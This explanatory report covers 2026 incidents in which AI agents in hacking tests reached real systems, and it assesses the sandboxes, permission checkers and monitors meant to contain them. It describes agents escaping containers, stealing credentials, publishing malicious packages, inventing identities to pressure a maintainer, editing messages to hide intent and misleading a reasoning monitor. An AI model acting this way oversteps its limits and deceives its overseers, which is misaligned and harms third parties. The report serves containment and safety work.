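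The agents could send only limited kinds of request through the mirror, which made it an awkward way to use the internet. On July 9 they found a better way through Modal, a cloud platform where a customer had put a similar hacking benchmark, CyberGym, online without requiring a login. They exploited CyberGym, gained administrator rights inside the customer's container, and used the container to run scripts and contact other services. Modal confirmed that its platform and isolation had held. This is only modest evidence that sandboxes hold against capable models, because it isn't clear how hard the agents tried to break out of Modal's.

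The agents also needed accounts. On July 10 one of them found 14 working Hugging Face access tokens in a public dataset and shared them with the others. The tokens belonged to ordinary users. All of them allowed uploads, but they did not give access to Hugging Face's internal systems.

Early on July 11, an agent uploaded a dataset that exploited a zero-day in how Hugging Face's servers read one type of file. A production server opened the dataset and returned secrets from its environment. Less than 12 hours later, agents ran their own commands there using a template-injection flaw, in which a server runs part of the data it receives as code.

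The servers held credentials that opened other systems. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code on one server to administrator-level access across several clusters, which are groups of machines that Hugging Face manages together. OpenAI gives the following tally of what they reached:

- They ran code on 41 production servers and gained full control of at least one of the underlying machines.
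- They downloaded four private code repositories and some private benchmark data, including a 731-megabyte file from a user's account.
- They took credentials for databases, cloud accounts, the company's private network and its messaging platform.
- They changed one private code repository and proposed merging the change, but it never reached production.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence that the agents had tampered with public models or datasets. The company cut off their access on July 13.

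Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the roughly 700 attackers ran OpenAI's internal research model and 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are uncertain because the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse transcripts that were too long for people to read in six days. Many of the attackers, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on July 12. The investigators don't know why, so the damage isn't a reliable upper limit on what such a group could do.

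### Which known controls would have broken the chain

| Boundary | What failed | Control that would have helped | State in July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container around each run | Agents took over the virtual machine underneath | gVisor, or a separate microVM for each run | Defeated |
| Firewall against direct traffic | Nothing; it blocked the attempt | Already in place | Held |
| Package mirror | Flaws let agents send requests through it | Fixed package collection with no internet connection | Absent |
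| Separation between runs | Agents could write to a shared cache | Read-only packages, with no storage shared between runs | Weak |
| CyberGym program on Modal | Anyone could reach it and exploit it | A login requirement | Absent |
| Users' access tokens | 14 tokens in a public dataset still worked | Searching for exposed tokens and cancelling them | Weak |
| Hugging Face's dataset servers | Zero-days exposed secrets and ran commands | Opening each upload in a sandbox that holds no credentials | Weak |
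| Hugging Face's internal systems | Stolen credentials opened several clusters | Narrower credentials and separate clusters | Weak |

The package mirror offered the earliest and simplest chance to stop the attack. With a fixed set of packages and no internet connection, the mirror couldn't have relayed requests to Modal or Hugging Face. The agents would have needed another way out, and the firewall had already stopped an agent that controlled its own virtual machine. This is the best evidence in the incident for McKerchar's view that familiar precautions still work.

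A stronger container would not have been enough to keep the agents off the internet. They were already reaching it through the mirror on July 8, a day before the two reported container escapes, and running everything in microVMs with access to the same mirror would have left that route open. *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face*, written by a Linux container specialist at iximiuz Labs, concludes from the incident that "containers don't contain" because kernels have flaws. That is still a good reason to stop using containers as the main barrier.

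The agents quickly regained internet access, about two days after the rebuilt mirror started, which supports Cotra's view. According to Willison (2026), a later update to Artifactory listed eight flaws credited to OpenAI. The company couldn't have patched flaws that nobody had reported. An operator who gives thousands of capable agents access to a complicated service should therefore assume that one of them may break it, even if the service is up to date.

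The controls in the table don't depend on knowing about a particular flaw, so Hugging Face could have used them to limit the damage even though it didn't know about the flaws in its dataset servers. It would still have had a break-in to investigate, but the break-in probably wouldn't have spread across several clusters.

In a separate set of failures at OpenAI on July 19, agents used a recently disclosed Linux kernel flaw to escape one of the mirror's containers and take control of its host machine. The flaw was a real example of the kind of weakness that SandboxEscapeBench plants, and updating the kernel would have fixed it. In another run that day, agents found signing keys that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the mirror's cache and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI could have prevented this by clearing the cache and replacing the keys.

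The agents then gained administrator rights over an OpenAI research cluster and read 956 stored secrets. They also created connections that may have exposed part of the company's internal systems to the internet. OpenAI says these events did not contribute to the attack on Hugging Face, which had ended six days earlier. The research environment trusted the mirror so much that an agent controlling it could move on to systems unrelated to installing packages.

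### OpenAI's rebuilt environment

On July 20, OpenAI began requiring a microVM for every workload in this research environment and temporarily denied all outgoing network access. It blocked the agents' access to the package mirror and later removed the mirror. If these changes had been in place two weeks earlier, the agents would have lost the route they used to reach Modal and Hugging Face.

OpenAI's longer-term design puts two separate network barriers around high-risk code, one at the sandbox and one at the surrounding cluster, so an agent that defeats the first should still face the second. OpenAI also wants to prevent agents, and any service they take over, from changing their own network limits. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) extends the isolation rules to software that might be compromised while processing a model's output, such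 as a grading program that has to open files an agent has written.

The remaining opening is a web cache, a service that supplies stored copies of web pages. High-risk workloads can't otherwise use the internet, directly or through another system, but some are allowed to use this cache. Other workloads can get permission to fetch live pages through it. In May, agents used an earlier version of the cache, together with exposed Hugging Face tokens, to upload files and set up a relay on Hugging Face's platform. The cache now has tighter rules, but agents can still send it requests, so it needs the same suspicion that the package mirror should have received.

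The microVM requirement also seems less reassuring given the escapes Trail of Bits published on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's technical report. An agent that breaks out of its microVM should still face the cluster's network controls, but those controls protect less if the agent can reach and change them from the host. The only way for an operator to find out whether it can is to attack the whole system.

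OpenAI plans to do this continuously with its own models. The tests would look for flaws in the software, the supporting services and the settings that connect them, because checking each part separately might miss an attack that combines flaws in all three. In late August the company was still using its existing security teams for the first assessments while it worked on automated testing. It says it has hardened the environment and attacked it, but it didn't report in its August or September accounts how often those attacks succeeded.

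The work delayed OpenAI's training. The company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and on August 18 a significant number of training and testing workloads still had to be moved to the new environment. It restarted its largest planned training run on August 28. Smaller operators have less to move, but they may have fewer people who can tell whether two network barriers are independent.

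### What would settle the question

*Path to Astra* (2026) places Astra, OpenAI's next major model, in the company's highest category of cybersecurity risk, which covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. During expert-led tests, Astra found flaws in a hardened web browser and combined them into an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. It also found a way to go from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system.

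Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a narrower result. The model exploited a browser's JavaScript engine while the browser's sandbox was switched off. In normal use, the attack would have needed another flaw to escape the sandbox. OpenAI's test included that last step, so it is much stronger evidence about sandboxes.

Neither test used a microVM built for a harness. But containers share the host's kernel, so Astra's attack on the operating system is a reason not to use a container as the main barrier, even a fully patched one.

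A more decisive experiment would put the strongest models inside a complete environment of the kind OpenAI now describes and explicitly ask them to escape. The environment would have current software, a microVM with as few devices as possible, no useful credentials, a fixed package collection and two independent network barriers. The models would run without cyber safeguards and with budgets as large as those in real capability tests. Some would work in groups, since the July agents achieved more together. An outer layer would have to keep any agent that escaped away from real systems, as the virtual machine does in SandboxEscapeBench.

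The published results would need to say which layers failed and how many attempts each failure took. An escape from the microVM that stopped at the second network barrier would mean something very different from an agent reaching the internet. The testers should also publish results in which nothing escaped, along with the number of runs, because a short list of failed attempts proves little. If n independent runs produce no escapes, the 95% upper limit on the chance of an escape in each run is approximately

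3 / n

After 300 clean runs, the chance of an escape in each run could therefore still be as high as 1%. To expect no more than one escape among 20,000 agents, an operator would need about 60,000 clean runs. At a dollar each, these would cost about $60,000, but runs as long as those in July would cost far more. The calculation assumes that agents don't share discoveries. It also assumes that the model and the environment stay the same, so the operator would have to test again after every major update.

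Trail of Bits ran a test similar to this experiment on one layer, the virtual machine, and its agent escaped. A similar test of a whole environment would show whether the other layers can contain an agent that has escaped the virtual machine.

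## How often the boundary was simply left open

The agent in Trail of Bits' test had to break out of a virtual machine. In the four incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, Claude models reached real organisations without breaking out of anything, because their test machines already had internet access. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction because the models had not "escaped". If most incidents are like these, operators can prevent most of them with fairly ordinary checks.

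### Four tests that told Claude it was offline

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a target machine and find a hidden piece of data, called the flag. According to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, the exercises were built by Irregular, a company that tests models for AI laboratories. In its prompts, Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access but set no limits on where it could look for the flag. Claude worked alone for 10 to 34 hours in each run.

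The earliest incident dates from January 2026. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gave its target a network address that clashed with another machine's, which cut the target off. When its attempts to quit failed, it found a route to the internet and got into an outsider's machine. There it found a password in a file and used it to become an administrator. It collected more credentials, changed settings to make the machine easier to enter, and read one person's personal information, stopping only when it ran out of tokens.

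Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. It attacked the intended target for about 1,800 actions without success, then searched more widely and found a real company with a nearly identical name. The model attacked this company in four runs. In the run Anthropic studied most closely, it downloaded users' email addresses, read their data, deleted an account and copied chat histories before the service stopped responding. It also found accounts that Anthropic suspects other AI models had left behind.

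An internal research model lost its target when the target machine reached its 24-hour limit and shut down. The model scanned roughly 9,000 other addresses and took the machines it found for targets set up for other contestants. It broke into one company's system, downloaded files and installed a script for controlling the system remotely. Later it recognised the company's name as real and stopped.

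Claude Mythos 5 went to the greatest lengths. Within about 30 actions it had found credentials inside the exercise that gave it internet access, and by action 70 it had decided to publish a malicious software package that it expected the fictional company to install. It needed an email address to open an account on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, but most email services required a phone number. To buy a number, it tried to use other people's payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency. When that failed, it found a free email service that PyPI had not blocked. It published the package more than 1,300 actions after choosing the plan.

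Anthropic believes the 15 real systems that ran the package all belonged to security companies, which install new packages to inspect them. One company's scanner leaked credentials, which Claude used to enter that company's live database. Claude was preparing another package when its session timed out.

### What the first search missed

Anthropic did not notice any of this while it was happening. It began looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents. In its report of 30 July, Anthropic counted six runs among 141,006 reviewed, or about one in 23,500. The two affected organisations it had reached by then had not noticed the intrusions either.

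The search missed the January incident because Anthropic, to save time, had used an AI agent to pick out the transcripts of tests that might have had internet access, and the agent overlooked a batch. Staff found the batch in August while collecting transcripts for METR, which was preparing an independent investigation. They scanned it and discovered the January incident, the fourth, about seven months after it happened. Someone reading the network logs in January could have closed the route that Opus 4.6 used to reach the internet, but it stayed open, and the research model found it before the August discovery.

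On 9 September, Anthropic reported a search of about 481 million transcripts, covering everything from training runs to tests unrelated to hacking. The first stage looked for traces of internet access, such as public web addresses, so it didn't depend on knowing which tests were exposed. The search found the same four incidents, now totaling seven runs, and nothing else as severe.

That is fairly good evidence against a fifth incident of the same size at Anthropic. It isn't conclusive, since a Claude model reviewed what the first stage flagged, and when one of Anthropic's own monitors was tested on the Mythos 5 transcript, it accepted the model's claim that its surroundings were simulated. Open boundaries are also more common than the incident count suggests. A separate review of internal tests found several sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, although Anthropic says none led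 to a break-in outside the sandbox.

Anthropic's agreement with METR covers all four incidents. It gives the investigators an initial eight weeks, access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and permission to hear confidential information from employees. METR (2026) has also done an initial scan of its own tests, and reported in August that it had no evidence of agents hacking third parties in them.

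### How Anthropic's explanation changed

On 30 July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It had some grounds for this, since the prompts had given the models false information about the internet, and the models' reasoning mostly described what they found as part of the exercise. The newest of the three models had stopped on its own once it decided its target was real, which Anthropic took as a tentative sign that more advanced models behave better.

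By 31 August the company was blaming both its operational security and the models' behaviour. The September report went further and called the behaviour misaligned, citing the biased reasoning and recklessness that Anthropic found when it read the transcripts more closely and replayed parts of them. Even the encouraging case looked weaker, because when Anthropic replayed the research model's run from the point where it had recognised the company, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

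The damage also looked worse by September. In July, Anthropic had described stolen credentials and access to a database holding several hundred rows of the real company's data. In September, it added that Opus 4.7 had deleted a user's account.

The later explanation is more credible, partly because it rests on more work and partly because it is less convenient for Anthropic, which trained the models but did not build the test environment. It adds to the first explanation without replacing it, and Anthropic still considers a configuration error the proximate cause. The harm required both an open connection and a model inclined to attack outsiders.

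### The same mistake at three laboratories

OpenAI and Meta also had trouble with Irregular's tests. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models had internet access by mistake and broke into a real website with the same name as the fictional company in their exercise. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that a Meta model also compromised an outside organisation. Irregular told Semafor that this was not a "sandbox escape".

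Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* focuses on the name that a fictional company shared with a real one. Its engineers normally check for such matches, but this domain was little known and they missed it. Models from several customers then targeted it. Irregular says such incidents occur in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns, which made them hard to spot. It also says it typically has to deliver results within 48 to 72 hours.

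The exercise gave models the internal addresses where they should find the target. But telling an agent where to look doesn't forbid it from looking elsewhere, and in a handful of runs the models did.

Irregular says much less about why the internet connection was open. It also argues that the laboratories' disclosures concern one underlying issue and so are not materially separate incidents. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*: "A shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". Irregular gave no total, so nobody outside the company can say how many of its runs reached real systems.

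Irregular plans to recheck its fictional names before each run, in case someone has registered a matching domain since the exercise was written. Woodward pointed out that Irregular didn't say whether that had happened here. The remedy is sensible but minor, because the other three Anthropic incidents didn't depend on a shared name, and a closed connection would have made the name harmless in this one.

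The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* describes the pattern as a problem in the evaluation supply chain. That description fits the evidence about the connection, but it doesn't excuse the laboratories, which sent models without their usual safeguards into an environment whose isolation they had not adequately tested. Anthropic says that both it and its partner could have checked the connections and read the logs more carefully.

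### Internet access granted on purpose

AISI deliberately left the connection open because its agents needed to download tools and it wanted to measure what they could do with the resources of a real attacker. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one hacking challenge, in which seven models worked on two simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

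Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, across nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier messages to look harmless. It also sent files to real people, hoping that they or their AI coding tools would run them. It left public messages for other agents working on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

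The maintainer rejected the code. A member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being vigilant.

No agent escaped AISI's virtual machines or tried to. AISI had no monitor designed to watch the test itself, but its general security monitoring eventually detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. By then the behaviour had been going on for up to three days.

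Agents misbehaved in about 8% of AISI's runs, or one in 12, compared with one in 23,500 in Anthropic's July review. The tests differed too much to attribute the gap to internet access alone. For example, some of AISI's prompts wrongly led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within its scope. But the comparison does suggest that Anthropic's rate was low because its agents seldom ended up outside the exercise, and that the rate is little evidence of how safely they would behave once there.

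AISI accepts that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and didn't revisit the decision quickly enough. It now requires a positive reason for internet access and is building finer controls for its hacking tests, like those its other tests already had. A list of permitted websites would help only if it also limited what agents could do on them. Many security tools are on GitHub, but the agent also submitted its malicious code there, so the controls would have to allow downloads and block posting.

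AISI's follow-up work supports Anthropic's revised view of the model. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran simulated versions of the test and found that Mythos 5 often attacked people even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models. Yet UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

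### Testing every path before a run

Anthropic now asks its outside partners to verify before every evaluation that the sandbox can connect only to the service that runs the model, unless the test needs the internet.

A basic test of the boundary takes a few minutes. A script inside the exercise tries to contact a server the operator owns by web request, name lookup and direct connection, and the operator checks that nothing arrives. Running the script once on an online machine confirms that it can detect an open route, as the laptop run did for SandboxEval.

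The script has to cover every machine the agent might take over and use every credential the exercise contains. In the Opus 4.7 test, the agent's own container had a direct connection, so a check from there would have found it. But the research model and Opus 4.6 got out through other machines in the exercise, and Mythos 5 used credentials it had found along the way. An operator who tested only the agent's starting point could have declared those three environments sealed.

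Checking also has to continue during the run. The research model's target disappeared after 24 hours, so a check at the start would have missed it. A harness can check every few minutes that the target still responds and end the run if it doesn't. It can also raise an alarm at the first outside connection. Irregular says ordinary monitoring works poorly in hacking tests because almost everything in the logs looks like an attack. But in a test that should have no internet access, any outside traffic can trigger the alarm, whether or not it looks malicious. In runs lasting 10 hours or more, someone would have had time to respond.

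Anthropic also recommends that partners have the model under test look for weaknesses in the sandbox and try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access. It advises writing boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as statements of fact ("You do not have internet access"). If the network is open by mistake, the instruction still applies, but the statement is false and may lead the model to conclude that the internet it has found is a simulation.

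The same approach applies to credentials in ordinary work, such as the one that let PocketOS's agent delete live data while working in the staging environment. Before letting an agent into such an environment, the operator can search it for credentials and find out from each provider what they permit, without doing anything destructive. The operator should remove any credential that can delete live data or its backups.

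### How many incidents needed a new flaw

| Incident | What was open | Check or control that would have stopped it | New vulnerability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, January | Route through other machines in the exercise | Network test from every machine | No |
| Opus 4.7 | Direct internet connection | Network test from the agent's container | No |
| Internal research model | Route through the target machines | Network test from every machine | No |
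| Mythos 5 and PyPI | Internet access through credentials in the exercise | Network test using those credentials | No |
| OpenAI models in Irregular's test | Internet connection left on by mistake | Network test before the run | No |
| Meta model in Irregular's test | Internet connection left on by mistake | Network test before the run | No |
| AISI | Internet connection left on deliberately | Limits on sites and on posting | No |
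| PocketOS | Credential that could delete live data | Review of credentials and their permissions | No |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Package mirror with an internet connection | Fixed package collection, no connection | Yes |

One of these nine incidents (11%) required a previously unknown vulnerability. If the attacks by Opus 4.7, OpenAI's models and Meta's model are counted as a single incident, as Irregular prefers, the share is one in seven (14%). EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026) draws the same contrast between OpenAI's models, which exploited an unknown flaw, and Anthropic's, which used a connection that a configuration error had left open.

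The sample is small, and it contains only incidents that somebody found and disclosed. Six of the nine come from one testing company. Skilful escapes may also be harder to detect than careless ones, particularly if agents falsify their records as some did in July, so the true share of skilful escapes could be higher.

Ordinary mistakes have been the more frequent cause, and McKerchar is right that basic precautions would have prevented most of the known incidents. But the Hugging Face attack, the one incident that did require new flaws, was also the most serious. It accounted for most of the agents involved, about 700 compared with 18 runs in the Anthropic, AISI and PocketOS cases combined, and it reached much further into its victim's systems than any of the others. Operators who have closed every accidental opening therefore still have to deal with the connections they leave open on purpose.

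## How well reviewers and filters catch harmful instructions

When an operator deliberately leaves a connection open, a person or program can still check each request before it goes through. The benefit depends on how often the check fails, and even a small error rate can matter a great deal over a long run.

Suppose that a checker misses 5% of harmful instructions and that an agent makes 100 independent attempts. The chance that at least one gets through is

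1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4%

Halving the miss rate to 2.5% would lower this chance only to 92%. A harness can lower it further by ending the run after repeated refusals, as Claude Code does when nobody is present. If three refusals in a row end the run and the agent makes its attempts back to back, the chance is 1 − 0.95^3, or about 14%. This protection is lost if the operator keeps restarting the agent.

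False alarms also add up. A checker that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless actions produces 1,000 false alarms in a million actions. If ten of those million actions are harmful, about 99% of the alarms are false even when the checker catches all ten. Investigating the false alarms at half an hour each would take 500 hours.

A second checker, like a second sandbox layer, adds protection only if it catches instructions that the first one misses. Two checkers that each miss 5% of harmful instructions will together miss 0.25% if their failures are independent, but 5% if they miss the same ones.

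### How often people notice a dangerous command

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, but that rate doesn't show how they respond to dangerous ones, so Anthropic commissioned an experiment. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected these commands 13.6% of the time, while auto mode, Claude Code's automatic reviewer, blocked 89% of them. Testers rejected about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

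Anthropic has a commercial interest in this comparison. The testers also weren't protecting their own systems, and an engineer working on a live database would probably take more care. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

The study also shows that a second checker can add little. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, or about 5%. If the two had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16. Requiring both to approve every command would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

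Working developers describe similar habits. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without looking at it closely. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% did so. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way. This difference remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents, though heavier use may still explain it.

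Repetition is one likely cause. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites research showing that people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it. The prompts are also poor. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 public reports of agents misusing files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports the user had let the agent approve its own actions, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. Better prompts might help, since developers in the survey who inspected line-by-line changes to the code were less likely to approve destructive commands.

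### What automatic reviewers miss

Researchers first tested whether agents would refuse dangerous work on their own. RedCode, a 2024 benchmark, gave 19 models more than 4,000 risky cases in Python and Bash. According to Rashidi's summary, agents rejected risky operating-system actions more readily than code with subtle bugs. Those models are long out of date, and RedCode measured the agents' own choices, so it can't show how well today's separate reviewers work.

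Anthropic tested auto mode's classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and the classifier missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The classifier also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

Auto mode's quick first stage, used alone, missed 6.6% of the real dangerous actions and blocked 8.5% of the ordinary ones. Adding the slower second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms but let through more than twice as many dangerous actions. An operator with a weak sandbox might prefer to use the first stage alone, but with that many false alarms, Claude Code's limit of 20 refusals would end an ordinary run after about 235 actions.

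In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, someone who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

OpenAI's auto-review did somewhat better in the company's own tests, which used different cases. It missed 9.7% of artificial overeager actions and 0.7% of artificial prompt injections that tried to run remote code, steal secrets or upload data. When Trębacz and colleagues included injections aimed at deleting or altering data, the miss rate rose to 9.8%, mainly because auto-review rated the added cases as not serious enough to block. Auto-review approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. That suggests few false alarms, but a user's approval is weak evidence that a request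 was harmless.

Outside testing can expose failures that a company can then fix. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into recordings of real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. After Anthropic strengthened auto mode, Apollo tested it again with attacks it had kept secret. Auto mode caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across the shared and secret attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

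Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. No attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with auto-review. But only 0.09% succeeded against Claude models with auto mode switched off, so for Claude the test mostly measured the models' own resistance. Auto-review made a visible difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, since 19.03% of attempts succeeded without it.

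Willison wanted more independent confirmation of the perfect score. Running one scenario ten times also provides less information than running ten different scenarios. If the 72 scenarios count as 72 independent trials, the true attack success rate could still be as high as about 4%. Attackers who adapt to a defence have beaten many published filters. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that a security researcher got past auto mode in small trials later that month.

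### When nobody has told the checker the rule

Miss rates are much higher when a request leaves the limits of the agent's permission unclear. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks, such as cancelling old computing jobs when other people's jobs were nearby. Auto mode allowed 81% of the actions that exceeded the user's permission. Nearly half of these misses were edits inside the project folder, which auto mode doesn't review. Of the actions it did review, it allowed 70.3% of the forbidden ones and blocked 31.9% of the permitted ones. Ji and colleagues say these figures don't contradict Anthropic's 17% miss rate, because their tests deliberately placed forbidden targets next to permitted ones, while Anthropic's cases came from ordinary work.

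In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues ran the same tasks on the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026). Claude Code's permission checker approved 54% of the forbidden actions, Codex's approved 93% and Qwen Code's approved 80%. None of the checkers was significantly more likely to block a forbidden action than a permitted one.

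Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in the output of the agent's commands. In one task, the user asked the agent to remove old experiment files connected with a range of support tickets. The benchmark allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention this. Adding another company's checker wouldn't solve the problem, because it wouldn't have access to the rule either.

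Replacing the checker's model with a stronger one from the same company didn't reduce misses for Codex or Qwen Code. For Claude Code, misses fell from ten to one out of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to answer in the second stage and Claude Code treats a missing answer as a block. On 224 legitimate actions from another benchmark, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request saying which objects the agent could change, and had the checkers judge the same actions again:

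| Checker | Forbidden actions approved, original request | Same, with the rule stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | Same, with the rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Stating the rule also changed what the agents did. When they repeated the tasks with the added sentence, none proposed a forbidden action in 384 runs. But the researchers took the rules from the benchmark's answer key, so the rules were complete, whereas real operators will forget some. The tests also included no attackers. A benchmark's designers can write the rule more easily than a user who asks for a quick tidy-up, because they know which systems belong to the exercise.

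Some errors remained because a checker couldn't read the results of earlier commands, such as a search that showed who owned a job. In a separate comparison across several models, checkers missed 9% of forbidden actions after Yang and colleagues stated the rules, and 2% when the checkers could also read earlier results. Codex's reviewer sometimes rated an action as poorly authorised but still approved it because the likely damage seemed limited.

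A miss rate therefore means little without a description of the test. Yang and colleagues recommend that researchers report how they defined a forbidden action, which rules the request contained, and what information about the target the checker could access.

### Replaying the incidents of 2026

Both laboratories have tested their safeguards on records of their own incidents. Anthropic used the first three cases it had disclosed, and found that its checks would have flagged the following shares of the models' behaviour:

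| Check | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers | Over 40% of turns | Over 40% of turns | Over 40% of turns |
| Auto mode | 66% of actions | 55% of actions | 7% of actions |
| Monitor that reads reasoning | About 1% of actions | About 50% of actions during the attack | Flagged, probably only because the model described the harm |

The cyber classifiers, which block hacking requests in Anthropic's products, would have stopped all three runs, since a single flag can end a session. But they flagged the instructions for describing an offensive exercise, before the models had done anything. They would have stopped a well-behaved run just as quickly, so catching all three doesn't show that they can distinguish a practice target from a real company.

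Anthropic expects that auto mode would have prevented the harm in two of the three cases. In a small number of replays, Opus 4.7 generally left the real company alone after being blocked, while Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was blocked again. The figure for the research model may be low because its attack looked like an ordinary hacking exercise, which auto mode is instructed to allow.

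The monitor that reads reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it treated the model's statement that it was in a simulation as true. When Anthropic removed the reasoning from the monitor's input, the share of flagged actions rose from about 1% to about 50%. With the research model, however, the reasoning was useful, because the monitor flagged nothing when given only the actions and results. An operator could run one monitor with the reasoning and one without, since the two would at least fail on different cases.

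OpenAI's results look better, though the company gives less detail. It reports that in preliminary experiments, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each tested run from the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI also says its current monitor, which reads models' reasoning and actions, would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach.

The auto-review result shows that the reviewer could recognise dangerous actions when the harness sent them to it. But requests to the package mirror needed no permission, so an operator would have to make sure the harness sent those for review too.

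### Why a known incident is an easy test

Engineers who test a checker on a past incident already know what went wrong, so they can choose which behaviour to look for and adjust the checker until it finds that behaviour. This can favour the checker even if they don't intend it to. Anthropic reports that its newest blocking monitors reliably catch these incidents, but it had recently built those monitors to detect sandbox escapes. OpenAI likewise says that hindsight helped it improve its searches for the behaviour seen in July.

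A test made up entirely of disasters also can't measure false alarms, because a program that flagged every action would score 100%. To judge OpenAI's claim about paging staff, an operator would need to know how many other pages the same monitor would have sent that week, and how many of those would have been false.

The choice of incidents creates another bias, because engineers can replay only attacks that somebody discovered, and these are likely to be easier to detect than those nobody noticed. A long attack also gives a checker many chances, since flagging one action in a run of 1,000 counts as catching the incident, even if the flag comes after the damage.

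Testing a reviewer on recorded actions doesn't show how an agent would respond to a refusal. A live agent might stop, choose a safer method or look for a way around the block, and different models reacted differently in Anthropic's limited replays. OpenAI's test of individual actions shows which ones auto-review would have rejected, but not what 700 agents would have done next.

### Stopping an action and raising an alarm

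A check that runs before an action can prevent harm, whereas an alert raised afterwards can only shorten it and may come too late even for that. PocketOS, for example, lost its database in nine seconds. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitor finds something worrying, and expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That allows about an hour in total, roughly as long as Mythos 5's malicious package stayed online.

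Alerts are more useful when an attack takes days. The attack on Hugging Face did, and it consisted of many steps that each looked minor. A monitor can assess such steps together, while a reviewer deciding on one command may see nothing wrong. Monitoring also doesn't interrupt legitimate work. However, a false alert takes up a person's time and makes the next alert easier to ignore, whereas a false block makes the agent try another method.

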